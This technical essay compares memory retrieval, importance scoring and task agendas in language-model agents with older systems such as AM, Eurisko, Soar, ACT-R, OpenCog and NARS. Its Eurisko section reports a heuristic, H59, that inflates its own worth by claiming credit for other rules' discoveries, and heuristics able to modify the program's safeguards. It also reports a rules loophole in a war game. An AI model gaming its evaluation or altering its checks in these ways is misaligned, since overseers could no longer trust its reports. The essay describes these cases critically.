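*CAMeR* (2026), a different memory system that also strengthens the memories it uses, shows the divergence in a small test with 14 memories. Over 20 rounds, the memories that the system kept activating held weights between 0.92 and 1, while those it never accessed fell to about 0.82. In a longer test with more overlapping topics, the gap was much smaller, at 0.039. The weights confirm that reinforcement works as designed, but they don't measure whether the reinforced memories were more useful.

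Reinforcement often helps, because a character halfway through a conversation about the party will probably need the same memories for the next reply. LangChain's *How to use a time-weighted vector store retriever* presents it as a feature that often-used items "remain 'fresh'". ACT-R, a much older model of human memory, also makes a memory easier to retrieve each time it is used.

But in the generative agents' scaffold, a retrieval records only that the scaffold put the memory into a prompt. The model may have ignored it. *Measure Before You Manage* found a more extreme version in the coding-agent software it first tested, which reset the clock for everything it automatically included in a prompt, even items reduced to a short pointer. The paper treats this as a defect because the clock then doesn't distinguish items that were needed from those that were only displayed.

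Mesa-LLM avoids the cycle by counting the steps since it created a memory. But this means an old memory can never become recent again, however often a character needs it.

New observations also weaken the cycle because they start with the highest recency score, and a change of subject weakens it by lowering the relevance of memories the agent has often retrieved. A mistaken early choice therefore does the most lasting damage when an agent works on one subject for a long time, as a coding agent usually does.

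### Poignancy and usefulness

Poignancy is a sensible measure for a simulated town, since people remember a break-up better than a routine meal, but it is much less suitable for an agent that carries out tasks.

The rating prompt contains the scale and the memory but not the character's goals. One of the observations the paper lists for Isabella is "The refrigerator is empty". The model would presumably rate this mundane observation 1 or 2, even if she had to cater a party that day.

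Relevance can make up for a low importance rating, but only if the memory is much more relevant than the one it competes with. In a stream with ratings from 1 to 10, a memory rated 2 is two-thirds of a point behind one rated 8. If the similarities run from 0.5 to 0.8, the lower-rated memory's similarity must be 0.2 higher to make up the difference, other things being equal.

An optional exercise in Stanford University's *Creating Generative Agents*, an assignment for Park's course, shows how much relevance to a goal can differ from poignancy. Students receive 12 paragraphs, two of which help Isabella bake a vanilla cake, and lose a tenth of a point for each irrelevant paragraph their program retrieves. The goal determines which paragraphs are correct, even though a recipe has almost no poignancy. The main exercise also compares each program's top memories with a list prepared in advance.

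Later designers have reworded the rating prompt. *Measure Before You Manage* has the model rate a memory's future relevance to a software job. *Hierarchical Memory Orchestration for Personalized Persistent Agents* (2026) gives high ratings to users' constraints and final decisions when forgetting them would cause inconsistency or repeated questions. A note that an editor wants temperatures in Celsius should score well under that wording, even though it isn't poignant.

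Rewording the instructions is easier than giving the model the information it needs. Mesa-LLM's instructions define importance, on a scale of 1 to 5, as an entry's value to "a specific problem or task". But the prompt its code builds contains the new event and up to five recent memories without stating the task, so the model has to guess the task unless one of those entries mentions it. All three designs also rate a memory when they store it, or once per run, so they still depend on predicting what the agent will need.

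### When a character reflects

The importance score also determines when a character reflects on its memories. The scaffold adds up the scores of the events the character has recently perceived and starts a reflection when the total exceeds 150. Characters in the town reflected two or three times a day.

A reflection takes four steps:

1. The scaffold gives the model the 100 most recent records in the stream and requests the three most salient high-level questions that they could answer.
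2. It uses each question as a query and retrieves memories with the usual formula.
3. It gives those memories to the model and requests five insights, each with the numbers of the memories that support it.
4. It stores the insights in the stream as new memories, with pointers to the evidence.

Park and colleagues illustrate the benefit of reflections with a student called Klaus, who has to name one person to spend an hour with. Using only his observations, he picks Wolfgang, a dormitory neighbour he often passes but barely knows. When the stream also includes his reflections, he picks Maria, because he has concluded that they are both devoted to research.

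Raising every rating by the same amount changes how often a character reflects but not which memories it retrieves, a difference Park and colleagues do not discuss. Retrieval stays the same because min-max scaling subtracts the lowest value, but the trigger uses the unscaled ratings. If a new model rated every memory one point higher than the old one, raising the average from 2 to 3, a character would need 51 events to pass 150 instead of 76. It would reflect about 50% more often even though its life was no more eventful, and each extra reflection requires several calls to the model.

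If a model's ratings average less than 1.5, a character needs more than 100 events to reach the threshold for reflection. The model reads only the 100 most recent records, so it misses the earliest events that helped trigger the reflection.

Reflections can also bring old experiences back into use. Each insight enters the stream as a new memory, with its own recency and importance scores, even if the events behind it are days old. Unsound insights are stored the same way, and the agent can cite them as evidence in later reflections because the scaffold retrieves reflections along with other memories.

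### Plans in the same stream

The generative agents' scaffold stores plans in the memory stream with observations and reflections, whereas BabyAGI keeps its task list apart from its store of results. According to Park, a plan includes a place, a starting time and a duration. For example, Klaus plans to read for his research paper at his desk for 180 minutes from nine o'clock. The model first plans the day in large chunks, then by the hour, then in steps of five to 15 minutes. When somebody asks Isabella what she is excited about, the scaffold can retrieve her plan to decorate the café together with her trip to buy supplies and her reflection that she enjoys making people feel welcome.

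Sharing a stream lets the model consider observations, reflections and plans together, but it also means that a plan must outscore other memories to be included in the prompt. The formula does not include a plan's starting time, so the plan's recency score can fall as that time approaches. Suppose Isabella decides at eight in the morning to open the doors to guests at five the next afternoon. When the guests are due, the plan is 33 hours old. If the scaffold has not retrieved it in the meantime, its scaled recency in a two-day stream is 0.29, while an hour-old observation about pastries has 0.98.

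Repeated observations make it harder for other memories to enter the prompt. In the sample stream in Park's lecture, three of the five entries are "Giorgio is playing the piano", all with the same time. Identical sentences have the same relevance, and these also have the same recency. The formula does not lower a repeat's score, so if one of them ranks high enough to enter the prompt, the others probably will too, taking up space that a plan could have used.

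The party took place in the published run, with five characters at the café at five o'clock, so competition for retrieval did not prevent it. A scaffold can also avoid this competition by storing the current plan separately. LangChain's *GenerativeAgentMemory*, a reworking of the design, has a field for the character's current plan alongside the retriever that fetches its memories.

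## Agendas, goal stacks and commitments in older symbolic systems

Storing the current plan separately, as LangChain does, is an old idea in artificial intelligence. Between the 1970s and the 1990s, researchers wrote programs that kept lists of candidate tasks, stacks of unfinished goals, or records of what an agent intended to do. These programs worked on symbols, such as the name of a concept or a position on a grid, and followed handwritten if-then rules. The researchers had to specify in code several things that BabyAGI leaves to a prompt, including what makes one task more urgent than another and when to abandon a task.

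### How a task earned its priority in AM

Lenat's Stanford doctoral thesis, *AM* (1976), describes a program that explored elementary mathematics with no particular theorem to prove. AM started with 115 concepts, such as sets and equality, and about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb. Each concept had about two dozen slots for information such as its definition, examples and generalizations, and most of the slots were blank. Each task involved working on one slot of one concept, such as filling in examples of prime numbers.

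At any moment, AM had about 4,000 blank slots to fill. A task took about 18 seconds of processor time and a typical run got through about 200, so AM, like BabyAGI, left most of its possible work undone. Lenat guessed that at a typical moment only about six of the thousands of possible tasks would look reasonable to a person watching.

A task could join AM's agenda only if a heuristic supplied a reason for it, written as an English sentence and rated from 0 to 1,000. In one example, AM compares 244 random pairs of lists and finds only two pairs equal. A heuristic then proposes generalizing equality, because "a slightly less restrictive concept might be more interesting". It rates this reason at three times the ratio of failures to successes, or 3 × 242/2 = 363. A generalization of this sort led AM to the concept of two collections having the same size, its first step towards numbers.

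One formula combined the ratings $R_i$ of all the reasons for a task with the worth of the action (*A*), the slot (*F*) and the concept (*C*), each also a number from 0 to 1,000:

$$\text{priority}=\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{\sqrt{\sum_i R_i^2}}{1000}\right)\times(0.2A+0.3F+0.5C)$$

In Lenat's worked example, the task is to check the examples of prime numbers. Checking has a worth of 100, the examples slot 700 and the concept of primes 800, so the bracketed part of the formula comes to 630. The four reasons for the task are rated 200, 300, 200 and 500, and the square root of the sum of their squares is about 648. The priority is 0.648 × 630, or 408. Lenat calls the formula an ad hoc first guess that he left alone because it worked.

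If a second heuristic proposed a task already on the agenda, AM kept one copy and added the new reason to it. A fifth reason rated 300 would raise the priority in the example from 408 to 450, while a repeat of an old reason would add little or nothing. AM could recognise a repeated task because its action, slot and concept identified it exactly. But it compared reasons only as whole strings of text, so a reworded copy of the strongest reason would count as new and raise the priority to 516. BabyAGI has the same problem recognising repeated tasks, because its tasks are also free text.

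A task's priority also set its budget of time and memory. Dividing the priority by ten gave roughly the number of seconds AM would spend on the task, and dividing it by two gave the number of memory cells it could use. When either ran out, AM went on to the next task. BabyAGI has no such budget. It uses two of every three language-model calls to manage its list, whereas AM needed a little under a second to rate a task and place it on the agenda.

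### What the ranking contributed

Lenat tested the agenda by damaging it in several ways and watching what AM did.

| Change to AM | Effect |
|---|---|
| Give all 115 starting concepts the same worth | Same major discoveries in the same order, about three times as slowly, with the delay shrinking over the run |
| Hold every concept, old or new, at that worth throughout | About five times as slow, with the delay growing |
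| Pick at random from the top 20 tasks | About three times as slow |
| Alternate the top task with a random one | Rate of discovery falls by less than half |
| Count the reasons for a task and ignore their ratings | Whole classes of useful tasks never reach the top |
| Pick at random from the whole agenda, never drop a task, and start all concepts at the same worth | At least a hundred times as slow |

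AM worked surprisingly well with only a rough ordering of tasks, partly because each task's time budget depended on its priority. A task from far down the list had a low priority and used little time. BabyAGI has no such budget, so a pointless task uses the same three calls as a good one.

Picking from the top 20 tasks disrupted the order of AM's work more than it reduced its speed. AM would drop a topic in the middle, do a dozen unrelated tasks and then come back to it. This matters little for the final stock of mathematical concepts, but an agent that has to finish a report by six o'clock can't work that way.

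These experiments are weaker evidence than a modern ablation. Lenat built the program, ran the tests and judged the results himself, and he gave few precise figures because he thought AM was too ad hoc for them to mean much. The last test changed three things at once, so the collapse can't be attributed to random choice alone. But the first tests support his view that keeping poor tasks off the list matters more than ranking the rest finely. Earlier game-playing programs had also suggested this. BabyAGI's creation prompt does nearly the opposite, requesting new tasks after every result without requiring a reason for any of them.

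A bad setting could also trap AM in a loop. Lenat warned that if the examples slot was not worth more than the specializations slot, AM might keep narrowing a concept long after it had become empty.

AM had no test for being finished. A run ended when the computer's memory filled up, and the quality of the work had usually begun to fall by then. Lenat estimated that of the roughly 185 concepts AM added in a run, 25 were winners, 100 were acceptable and 60 were a waste of time. Haase (1987) partly rebuilt the program and, in *Discovery Systems*, blamed some of the decline on the heuristic that had led AM to numbers. That heuristic could not work on the form of concept it produced, so AM used it only once. A better ranking would not have helped, because an agenda can rank only the tasks that some rule proposes.

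### The dispute over what AM did

Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in a critique that shares the short title *AM* with the thesis, argued that AM's techniques were obscure despite its impressive performance. Their complaint was partly about the whole field. They open the paper, reprinted in 1990, by describing researchers who publish a "theory" that does not match their program in detail and then treat the program's success as support for the theory.

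Lenat admitted to some sloppiness in the thesis but maintained that the agenda and the rest of the control code worked as described, and that the complicated parts were inside individual heuristics. He and John Seely Brown replied in *Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work* (1984), which gives much of the credit to the programming language, Lisp. AM stored its concepts as short pieces of Lisp code, and because Lisp has close ties to mathematics, a small change to the code often produced another sensible mathematical concept. As the definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, such changes stopped producing useful results.

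If that is right, AM's agenda deserves less credit than the thesis gave it, because the tasks it ranked were unusually likely to succeed. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich later called AM a "methodological failure" because nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to explain its successes and failures. Nakajima's description of BabyAGI also does not match his program, but the published script is so short that a reader can find the discrepancy in a few minutes.

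### Eurisko and the rule that took credit

Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) explains that AM's successor, Eurisko, could improve its own heuristics, which AM could not do. Eurisko treated each heuristic as another concept to examine and modify, with its own worth.

Eurisko also kept a separate agenda for each topic, so that it would not abandon a subject as soon as results became scarce. Before starting the top task, it re-rated the reasons for that task, because reasons can become outdated. If the task then fell below the next one, Eurisko put it back in the list and re-rated the task that had moved to the top. This avoided re-rating the whole list, on the assumption that waiting tasks only lose value until a heuristic supplies a new reason. BabyAGI doesn't store reasons for its tasks, so it can't re-rate them this way.

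Eurisko usually returned a failed task to its agenda and added new tasks that might make the failed one possible. If one of the new tasks succeeded, the failed task's priority was supposed to rise. BabyAGI does not distinguish failure from success, since it counts any reply to the execution prompt as a result.

A heuristic could also inflate its own rating. One of the first heuristics that Eurisko created, H59, quickly reached a worth of 999, almost the maximum. Lenat could not at first see why, but it turned out that H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever some other rule made a highly rated conjecture. Other things being equal, Eurisko selected heuristics of higher worth, so the false credit could put H59 ahead of the rules that had actually made the conjectures. Lenat does not report how much useful work this displaced.

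He found the fault hard to prevent because the heuristics could change any safeguard he wrote in Eurisko's code. He eventually put a small part of the program where the heuristics could not modify it. The same precaution makes sense in a language-model agent if the model can edit both its work and the record the scaffold uses to judge that work.

A person also corrected Eurisko's priorities throughout its best-known project, which was to design fleets for a science-fiction war game. Lenat reviewed the results after about every 12 hours of running time, removed heuristics he thought invalid and rewarded those he liked. The fleets won national tournaments in 1981 and 1982. Lenat gave himself 60 per cent of the credit for the first win and Eurisko 40 per cent, so the victory is poor evidence that an agenda can run well unattended.

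### Soar's temporary goals

*SOAR* (1987), by John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom, describes a cognitive architecture, a general framework for building programs that think in a broadly human way. Soar has no list of waiting tasks. Instead, on each cycle, its rules propose possible next steps and preferences among them, for instance that one step is better than another, and a fixed procedure uses these preferences to choose. If the preferences do not settle the choice, Soar has reached an impasse and automatically creates a subgoal to resolve it.

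If the Leeds weather agent were written in Soar, its rules might propose both checking for wind warnings and looking up the record rainfall, with no preference between them. Soar would then create a subgoal to resolve the tie. It might simulate each step and find that the report needs only the warnings. The resulting preference for checking the warnings would break the tie, and Soar would remove the subgoal and its temporary data. A learning mechanism called chunking can also store the outcome as a new rule, so that the same tie need not recur.

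In Soar, work on a subgoal can also reach an impasse, which creates another subgoal, so subgoals form a stack. When Soar settles a choice high in the stack, it removes all the subgoals below that choice at once. In LangChain's search-equipped BabyAGI run, the data-gathering tasks remained after the need for them had passed, which can't happen with a Soar subgoal.

The drawback is that Soar's goal stack holds only what is blocking progress now. "Send the report by six" is not an impasse at two in the afternoon, so a Soar programmer has to store it as ordinary data and write a rule that fires at the right time. In a system with a task list, it can stay on the list until it is needed.

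### When to keep an intention

Task lists also help an agent stick to its decisions, and the theory of such commitment began in philosophy. Michael Bratman, in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), argued that people with limited time form intentions so that they do not have to decide everything afresh at each moment. An editor who intends to broadcast the weather at six can start looking for a presenter and ignore offers to fill the same slot with a concert. Computer scientists built this idea into belief-desire-intention agents, which keep separate records of their beliefs about the world, their desired outcomes and the actions they have committed to.

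By that standard, neither of the 2023 programs has firm intentions. Auto-GPT chooses each step afresh, and BabyAGI lets the model rewrite the whole list after each task. The goals at the top of Auto-GPT's prompt are closer to desires than to intentions.

Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff, in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (1991), defined three strategies for giving up an intention. With blind commitment, an agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. With single-minded commitment, it also drops the intention if it believes success has become impossible. With open-minded commitment, it drops the intention when it believes it has succeeded or when the aim is no longer one of its goals.

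If the forecast service shuts down for good, a blindly committed weather agent loops, requesting the forecast forever. A single-minded agent stops once it recognises that the service is gone. If the editor cancels the report while the service is still working, the single-minded agent carries on, but an open-minded agent stops. All three strategies depend on the agent's beliefs being right. An agent that wrongly believes it has sent the report will stop under any of them.

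The definitions don't specify how often an agent should check. David Kinny and Georgeff tested this in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991), using a simulated grid where holes appeared and vanished. An agent scored points by reaching holes in time, and its effectiveness was its share of the points available. The experiments varied how fast the grid changed, how long planning took and how many steps an agent carried out before reconsidering its plan. "Bold" agents finished the plan before reconsidering it, while "cautious" agents reconsidered after every step.

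When planning took time, bold agents did better in a slowly changing world, because cautious ones wasted effort reconsidering plans that were still good, while cautious agents did better when the world changed quickly. Bold agents improved if they also reconsidered when they noticed that the hole they were heading for had gone. So it helps for agents to reconsider in response to particular events as well as at sensible intervals.

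BabyAGI is as cautious as its design allows, since it updates its task list after every task. Sixty tasks take 180 calls to the model, 120 of them for creating and reordering tasks. If it updated the list only after every fifth task, the total would fall to 84. A forecast that changes every few hours hardly justifies a new plan after each search, though a gale warning might. Newer agents can make the opposite mistake, and Anthropic's engineers have seen Claude stick too closely to its task list.

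We can't tell from Kinny and Georgeff's grid experiments how often a language-model agent should reconsider its plan. Replanning in their simulation took time but did not damage the plan, so they had no reason to measure such damage. In BabyAGI, the model can lose tasks whenever it rewrites the task list, so reconsidering more often increases that risk.

### How far the comparison holds

| | BabyAGI | AM and Eurisko | Soar | Belief-desire-intention agents |
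|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where tasks come from | The model's reply to a creation prompt | Heuristics, with a reason for each task | Impasses in choosing a step | Goals, and plans for reaching them |
| What priority is | A position in the list | A number based on rated reasons | Preferences among possible steps | Existing intentions normally outrank new options |
| How duplicates are handled | An instruction in the prompt, with no check in the code | One copy, with the reasons pooled | Chunking can prevent a repeated impasse | Varies between programs |
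| When a task is dropped | When it comes off the front, or the reordering loses it | When its budget runs out or its priority is too low | When the impasse ends | On success, impossibility or a change of goals, depending on the strategy |
| What ends the run | A step limit or, in the later script, an empty list | Full memory or the user | Reaching the top goal | Often nothing, since the agent waits for new events |

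*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Theodore Sumers, Shunyu Yao and colleagues, 2023) describes language-model agents in terms borrowed from systems such as Soar. Its framework has a working memory, long-term memories for events, facts and skills, and a decision cycle in which the agent proposes, evaluates and selects actions. BabyAGI fits this cycle fairly well. Its creation prompt proposes tasks, its reordering prompt evaluates them, and the scaffold selects the first one.

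Robert Wray, James Kirk and Laird, one of Soar's designers, go further in *Applying Cognitive Design Patterns to General LLM Agents* (2025). They collect patterns that recur in older architectures, look for them in language-model agents and treat the missing ones as likely gaps. In one such pattern, followed by belief-desire-intention agents, the agent generates options, commits to one and reconsiders it later. Both papers offer frameworks for comparing designs, which can suggest what to build, but neither measures whether an agent with explicit commitments finishes more work.

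The comparison is weakest on how success is judged. The older programs could test their results by running code. AM could count the divisors of a number, Eurisko could simulate a battle between two fleets, and a Soar program can compare the current state with the one it wants to reach. Lenat made this a condition for choosing a subject, requiring that the program be able to carry out or simulate experiments. No such procedure can check whether a 150-word text on the weather is clear and includes everything a listener needs.

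Formal tests also helped Eurisko recognise when a "new" concept was really an old one, as many were. It could sometimes find this out by running two procedures on the same inputs and comparing the answers. This test does not work on tasks written in ordinary language, such as "research tomorrow's weather in Leeds" and "gather weather data for the report", but a language model can read them and give a reasonable opinion on whether they are the same task. The older systems could not have represented either task unless a programmer had first defined weather, research and reports for them.

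A formal test can still measure the wrong thing. In the war game, damage to a ship's crew cut the number aboard to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship. The design was legal and helped win a tournament, but Lenat acknowledged that such discoveries had little to do with real naval design.

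AM is also a less reassuring precedent than its careful arithmetic suggests, because it had no final goal. Lenat counted that freedom among the advantages of mathematics as a subject. A program meant to explore can keep generating new tasks without this being a fault, but BabyAGI generates tasks in much the same open-ended way for jobs that are supposed to end.

AM's agenda also treated tasks as independent, which Lenat listed among several assumptions that were "clearly false" but did little harm. This assumption would do more harm in Leeds, where the agent needs the forecast before it can write the report. BabyCatAGI's list of dependencies suits such work better than AM's formula.

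Some of AM's bookkeeping would work in a language-model agent without any formal definition of the task. A scaffold could store a reason with each item, keep every item until something explicitly removes it, and limit how many calls a minor item may use. The language model would still have to judge whether the reasons were good and whether two items were the same, and the older programs offer no evidence of how well it would do that.

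## Activation and attention budgets in older cognitive architectures

ACT-R, a model of human memory, ranks things to remember, whereas AM's agenda ranked things to do. John Anderson, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, introduced ACT-R in 1993 as the successor to theories he had been building since the 1970s. Like Soar, it is a cognitive architecture that runs on if-then rules. It stores facts, such as 3 + 4 = 7, in small units called chunks. Each chunk has an activation, a number that determines how likely ACT-R is to retrieve it and how quickly, and each use makes the chunk easier to retrieve.

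In ACT-R, a chunk's activation depends only on when it was used before and on the current task. ACT-R has no rating for a chunk's importance.

### Activation as the odds of being needed

Anderson and colleagues set out the equations in *An Integrated Theory of the Mind* (2004). The activation $A_i$ of chunk *i* has two parts:

$$A_i=B_i+\sum_j W_jS_{ji},\qquad B_i=\ln\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{n}t_k^{-d}\Big)$$

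$B_i$ is the base level, which reflects past use. The chunk has been used *n* times, $t_k$ is the time since the *k*-th use, and *d* sets how fast each use fades. Modellers usually set *d* to 0.5, so a use counts for one divided by the square root of its age, and a use four times as old counts half as much. The other part of the activation comes from the current goal, where $W_j$ is the attention given to element *j* and $S_{ji}$ is the strength of the association between that element and the chunk.

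Anderson (1996), in *ACT*, explains the logarithm and the plus sign by interpreting activation as the logarithm of the odds that the chunk will be needed. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds from past use by a factor for the present context, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Anderson illustrates this with Lael Schooler's analysis of headlines in the *New York Times*. The word "AIDS" had a 1.8 per cent chance of appearing in the headlines on a given day, but a 75 per cent chance if "virus" also appeared. The context multiplied the odds by about 164, which raised their logarithm from −4.0 to 1.1.

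The generative agents' formula also adds a term for past use to a term for context, but its scaled components are not log odds, so a total of 2.6 out of 3 does not correspond to any probability that the character will need the memory.

### The data behind the equation

In *Reflections of the Environment in Memory* (1991), Anderson and Schooler compared experiments on human memory with three records of what people had needed to remember: two years of *New York Times* headlines, a collection of parents' speech to children, and nearly five years of Anderson's e-mail. For each word or correspondent, they used its appearances in the past 100 days (or 100 utterances) to predict whether it would appear in the next day (or utterance).

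In all three records, the odds fell as a power of the time since the last appearance, with exponents between 0.73 and 0.83. An exponential curve, which loses the same fraction every hour, did not fit. In the nineteenth century, Hermann Ebbinghaus measured how much he retained of lists of nonsense syllables after delays from 20 minutes to 31 days. His results also followed a power curve, which drops steeply at first and then flattens. The generative agents' recency decays exponentially, so it does not match the shape of human forgetting.

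The 2004 paper also tests the equations on an experiment in which people practised for ten days at recognising sentences such as "A hippie was in the park". Each person and place appeared in either one sentence or three. People responded more slowly when the person and place appeared in more sentences, and they got faster with practice. ACT-R's predicted times correlated with the measured times at 0.986. The model had only two parameters fitted to these data, and both just convert activation into milliseconds. This is strong evidence about how fast people recognise sentences they have practised, but it does not show which notes help a software agent finish a job.

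The standard equation also doesn't fit everything known about human memory. People remember something longer if they study it at well-spaced intervals than if they study it twice in quick succession. Pavlik and Anderson, in *An ACT-R Model of the Spacing Effect*, acknowledge that ACT-R had no mechanism for this at the time, and propose a decay rate that varies between uses. The 1991 model had also let the rate vary, so the standard equation, with its single fixed *d*, left out part of the earlier account. *Understanding ACT-R* (2013), a tutorial by an outsider to the field, complains that the definition of the decay rate changes from source to source without explanation. A designer who adopts "ACT-R decay" therefore has to specify which version.

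### One recent use against twenty older ones

The clearest difference between ACT-R's base level and the generative agents' recency is that recency depends only on the last retrieval. In an invented example, the weather agent in Leeds retrieved one note once, an hour ago, and a second note 20 times, every 8 hours from 160 hours ago to 8 hours ago. The base levels use *d* = 0.5 with time in hours.

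| | Note used once | Note used 20 times |
|---|---|---|
| ACT-R base level now | 0 | 0.99 |
| ACT-R base level after 100 more hours without use | −2.31 | 0.41 |
| Generative agents' recency now | 0.995 | 0.961 |
| Generative agents' recency after 100 more hours without use | 0.603 | 0.582 |

The often-used note ranks first under ACT-R and second under the generative agents' rule. Under ACT-R, its lead grows while neither note is used, because the activation from a single recent use decays quickly. The other note would rank first only if the agent had used it within about the last eight minutes. Measuring time in seconds would lower both base levels by 4.09 and leave the gap unchanged.

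Counting every use works well for a note the agent needs every day, such as the editor's preference for Celsius, but it is riskier when an agent loops. If the agent retrieved a useless note 20 times in a few minutes a month ago, that note's base level today is still higher than that of any note used only once, more than 1.8 hours ago. The generative agents' rule would have recorded only the last of those retrievals. ACT-R models can also get stuck in loops, because retrieving a chunk raises its activation and makes an immediate second retrieval more likely.

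ACT-R also has trouble with notes that are rarely used but important. The warning about stale forecast figures, stored a month ago and never used since, has a base level of −3.29. The agent is unlikely to retrieve it unless it is strongly associated with the current goal. Activation estimates how likely a memory is to be needed, but not how much harm missing it would cause. An importance score could fill this gap if it measured that harm, though poignancy is a poor measure of it.

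### The goal's fixed supply of attention

The part of activation that comes from the goal has a budget. *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (2025) states that the goal's elements divide a constant total equally. If the total is 1, each of *n* elements gets a weight $W_j$ of 1/*n*, so adding an element leaves less attention for the others.

The strength of an association is $S-\ln(\text{fan})$, where the fan is the number of chunks linked to the element and $S$ is often about 2. Suppose the goal contains only "gusts", which is linked to two notes. Each note gains $2-\ln 2$, or 1.31. If the goal also contains "Leeds", a note linked only to "gusts" gains half as much, 0.65.

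Cosine similarity has no such penalty for common words. If every note in the store is about the weather in Leeds, all of them can be similar to a question about Leeds, although the word doesn't distinguish them. But with the values that suit ACT-R experiments, the penalty would be far too strong for this store. If *S* = 2 and 400 notes are linked to "Leeds", the strength is 2 − ln 400, or −3.99, so putting the word in the goal would make all of those notes harder to retrieve. At this value of *S*, the strength is negative for any element linked to eight or more chunks, and an agent might store far more than eight in a week.

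ACT-R can also retrieve nothing, because a chunk's activation has to exceed a threshold. Random noise makes retrieval probabilistic. At a typical noise setting, with the threshold midway between the two notes in the table, ACT-R would retrieve the often-used note 77 per cent of the time and the other 23 per cent. Anderson and Schooler's theory has a related rule: a memory search should stop once the chance of needing the next item, times the gain from finding it, is less than the effort of looking. The generative agents' scaffold has no minimum score, so it fills the available space even if the best remaining memory is useless.

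### Importance as money in OpenCog

OpenCog, a long-running project to build a general artificial intelligence, applies a budget to its stored items through a system called economic attention allocation. It keeps its knowledge in a network of nodes and links, both called Atoms. Each Atom holds amounts of two kinds of importance, which *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023) describes as artificial currencies. According to *Patterns of Cognition* (2021), short-term importance guides which Atoms get processing time, and long-term importance guides which ones stay in the computer's working memory.

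An Atom gains importance, called wages, when it is useful to a process for a current goal. It loses importance, called rent, while it is in the attentional focus, the set of Atoms whose short-term importance exceeds a threshold. Importance also spreads along links. In the simplest transfer, the program subtracts an amount *Q* from one Atom's importance and adds it to a neighbour's, so the total stays the same.

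When the total is fixed, giving one item more importance leaves less for the others. Suppose the Leeds agent has 100 units to divide among four notes, with 40 on the forecast, 30 on wind warnings, 20 on the editor's preference for Celsius and 10 on record rainfall. Strong gusts appear in the forecast, and the agent raises wind warnings to 60. The other three notes must lose 30 units in total. If each loses units in proportion to what it holds, they end with 22.9, 11.4 and 5.7. With a threshold of 15, the Celsius note drops out of focus although the editor's preference hasn't changed, and the report may give temperatures in Fahrenheit.

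In the generative agents' scaffold, rating one memory 10 takes no points from any other, so the model could rate every memory 8. Min-max scaling can lower other scores when a memory sets a new extreme, but it fixes the range of the scores, not their sum. Memories compete for a fixed quantity only when they have to fit in the context window, after the scaffold has scored them. A fixed total of importance points would prevent inflated ratings, but it would also lower the scores of old memories whenever something new looked urgent.

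Separating short-term from long-term importance would help with the warning about stale figures, because the warning could drop out of the focus during the day without being deleted. The generative agents' design has one importance score and keeps everything, so it does not need the distinction. An agent whose store has a size limit, such as Mesa-LLM's 200 entries, has to decide both what to focus on and what to delete.

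Assigning wages requires working out which Atoms contributed to a success. *Patterns of Cognition* leaves this to "whatever causal attribution mechanisms are operative". Such attribution can fail, as when Eurisko's rule H59 received credit for other rules' discoveries. The paper calls an exact calculation of the best allocation "insanely expensive". OpenCog uses a rough approximation, a spreading method that takes little computation.

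A resource budget can also limit processes. In *The AGINAO Self-Programming Engine* (2018), each thread of computation uses resources on every instruction and gains more when it detects a pattern. The engine discards a thread that runs out, "no matter what state it was in". A thread that repeats itself without finding anything new would run out, whereas BabyAGI's tasks have no budget to run out of. The engine would also discard a thread that ran out one step before its first discovery.

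### Priority as a chance in NARS

Pei Wang's Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, or NARS, is a program for reasoning with too little knowledge and time. It gives each item a budget of three numbers. Priority affects how soon the program works on the item, durability sets how slowly the priority fades, and quality represents the item's longer-term worth. *Neurosymbolic hybrid approach to driver collision warning* (2022), which applies NARS to traffic data, lists quality, past usefulness and relevance to the current context as influences on priority. These resemble importance, recency and relevance.

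NARS keeps its concepts in a structure called a bag and is more likely to draw those with higher priority. Suppose the chance is proportional to priority, and "check for wind warnings" has a priority of 0.2 in a bag where the priorities add up to 2. It has a 10 per cent chance on each draw, so it would take ten draws on average to come up, with a 12 per cent chance of not coming up in the first 20. If new items double the total, its chance on each draw falls to 5 per cent. OpenCog's transfers conserve importance, whereas NARS does not conserve priority, but raising one item's chance still lowers the others' because the chances always add up to 100 per cent.

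BabyAGI always takes the first task, so a task near the bottom of its growing list may never run. A bag gives every item it holds some chance of being chosen, which means it sometimes picks a poor item while a better one waits. This deliberate priority failure makes sense when the program's priorities aren't fully reliable, as is also true of a language model's ranking. It makes less sense when there is little time left, such as ten minutes before a report is due.

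NARS is still in use. *From Natural Language to Executable Narsese* (2026) runs a version of it to check formal translations of reasoning problems, and keeps only the examples for which the program reaches the expected answer. This tests whether the translations work but doesn't measure how much the budgets help.

### ACT-R's ideas in language-model agents

Some recent agents borrow directly from ACT-R. The closest connection is in *Personalized Interactions With a Social Robot*, where Sievers and Russwinkel run an ACT-R model alongside a language model and store a robot's encounters with people in ACT-R's memory. More often, designers borrow only a term or two. *My agent understands me better* (Hou, Tamoto and Miyashita, 2024) describes a dialogue agent that combines relevance and elapsed time with the number of past recalls, which the generative agents' formula leaves out. *Human-Like Remembering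 and Forgetting in LLM Agents* (Honda, Fujita and colleagues, 2025) proposes another memory architecture inspired by ACT-R.

Copying an equation does not guarantee copying its behaviour. *Memory Bear AI* (2025), which describes a memory product, puts ACT-R's sum of past uses inside a forgetting curve:

$$R=\text{offset}+(1-\text{offset})\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lambda t}{\sum_k t_k^{-d}}\right)$$

Here *R* is the memory's strength, λ sets the speed of forgetting, and the offset is a floor on the strength. If *t* is the time since the last use, a memory used once has a sum of $t^{-d}$, and the exponent becomes $-\lambda t^{1+d}$. With *d* at 0.5, the part above the floor shrinks faster as the memory ages. Anderson and Schooler found instead that forgetting slows as a memory ages.

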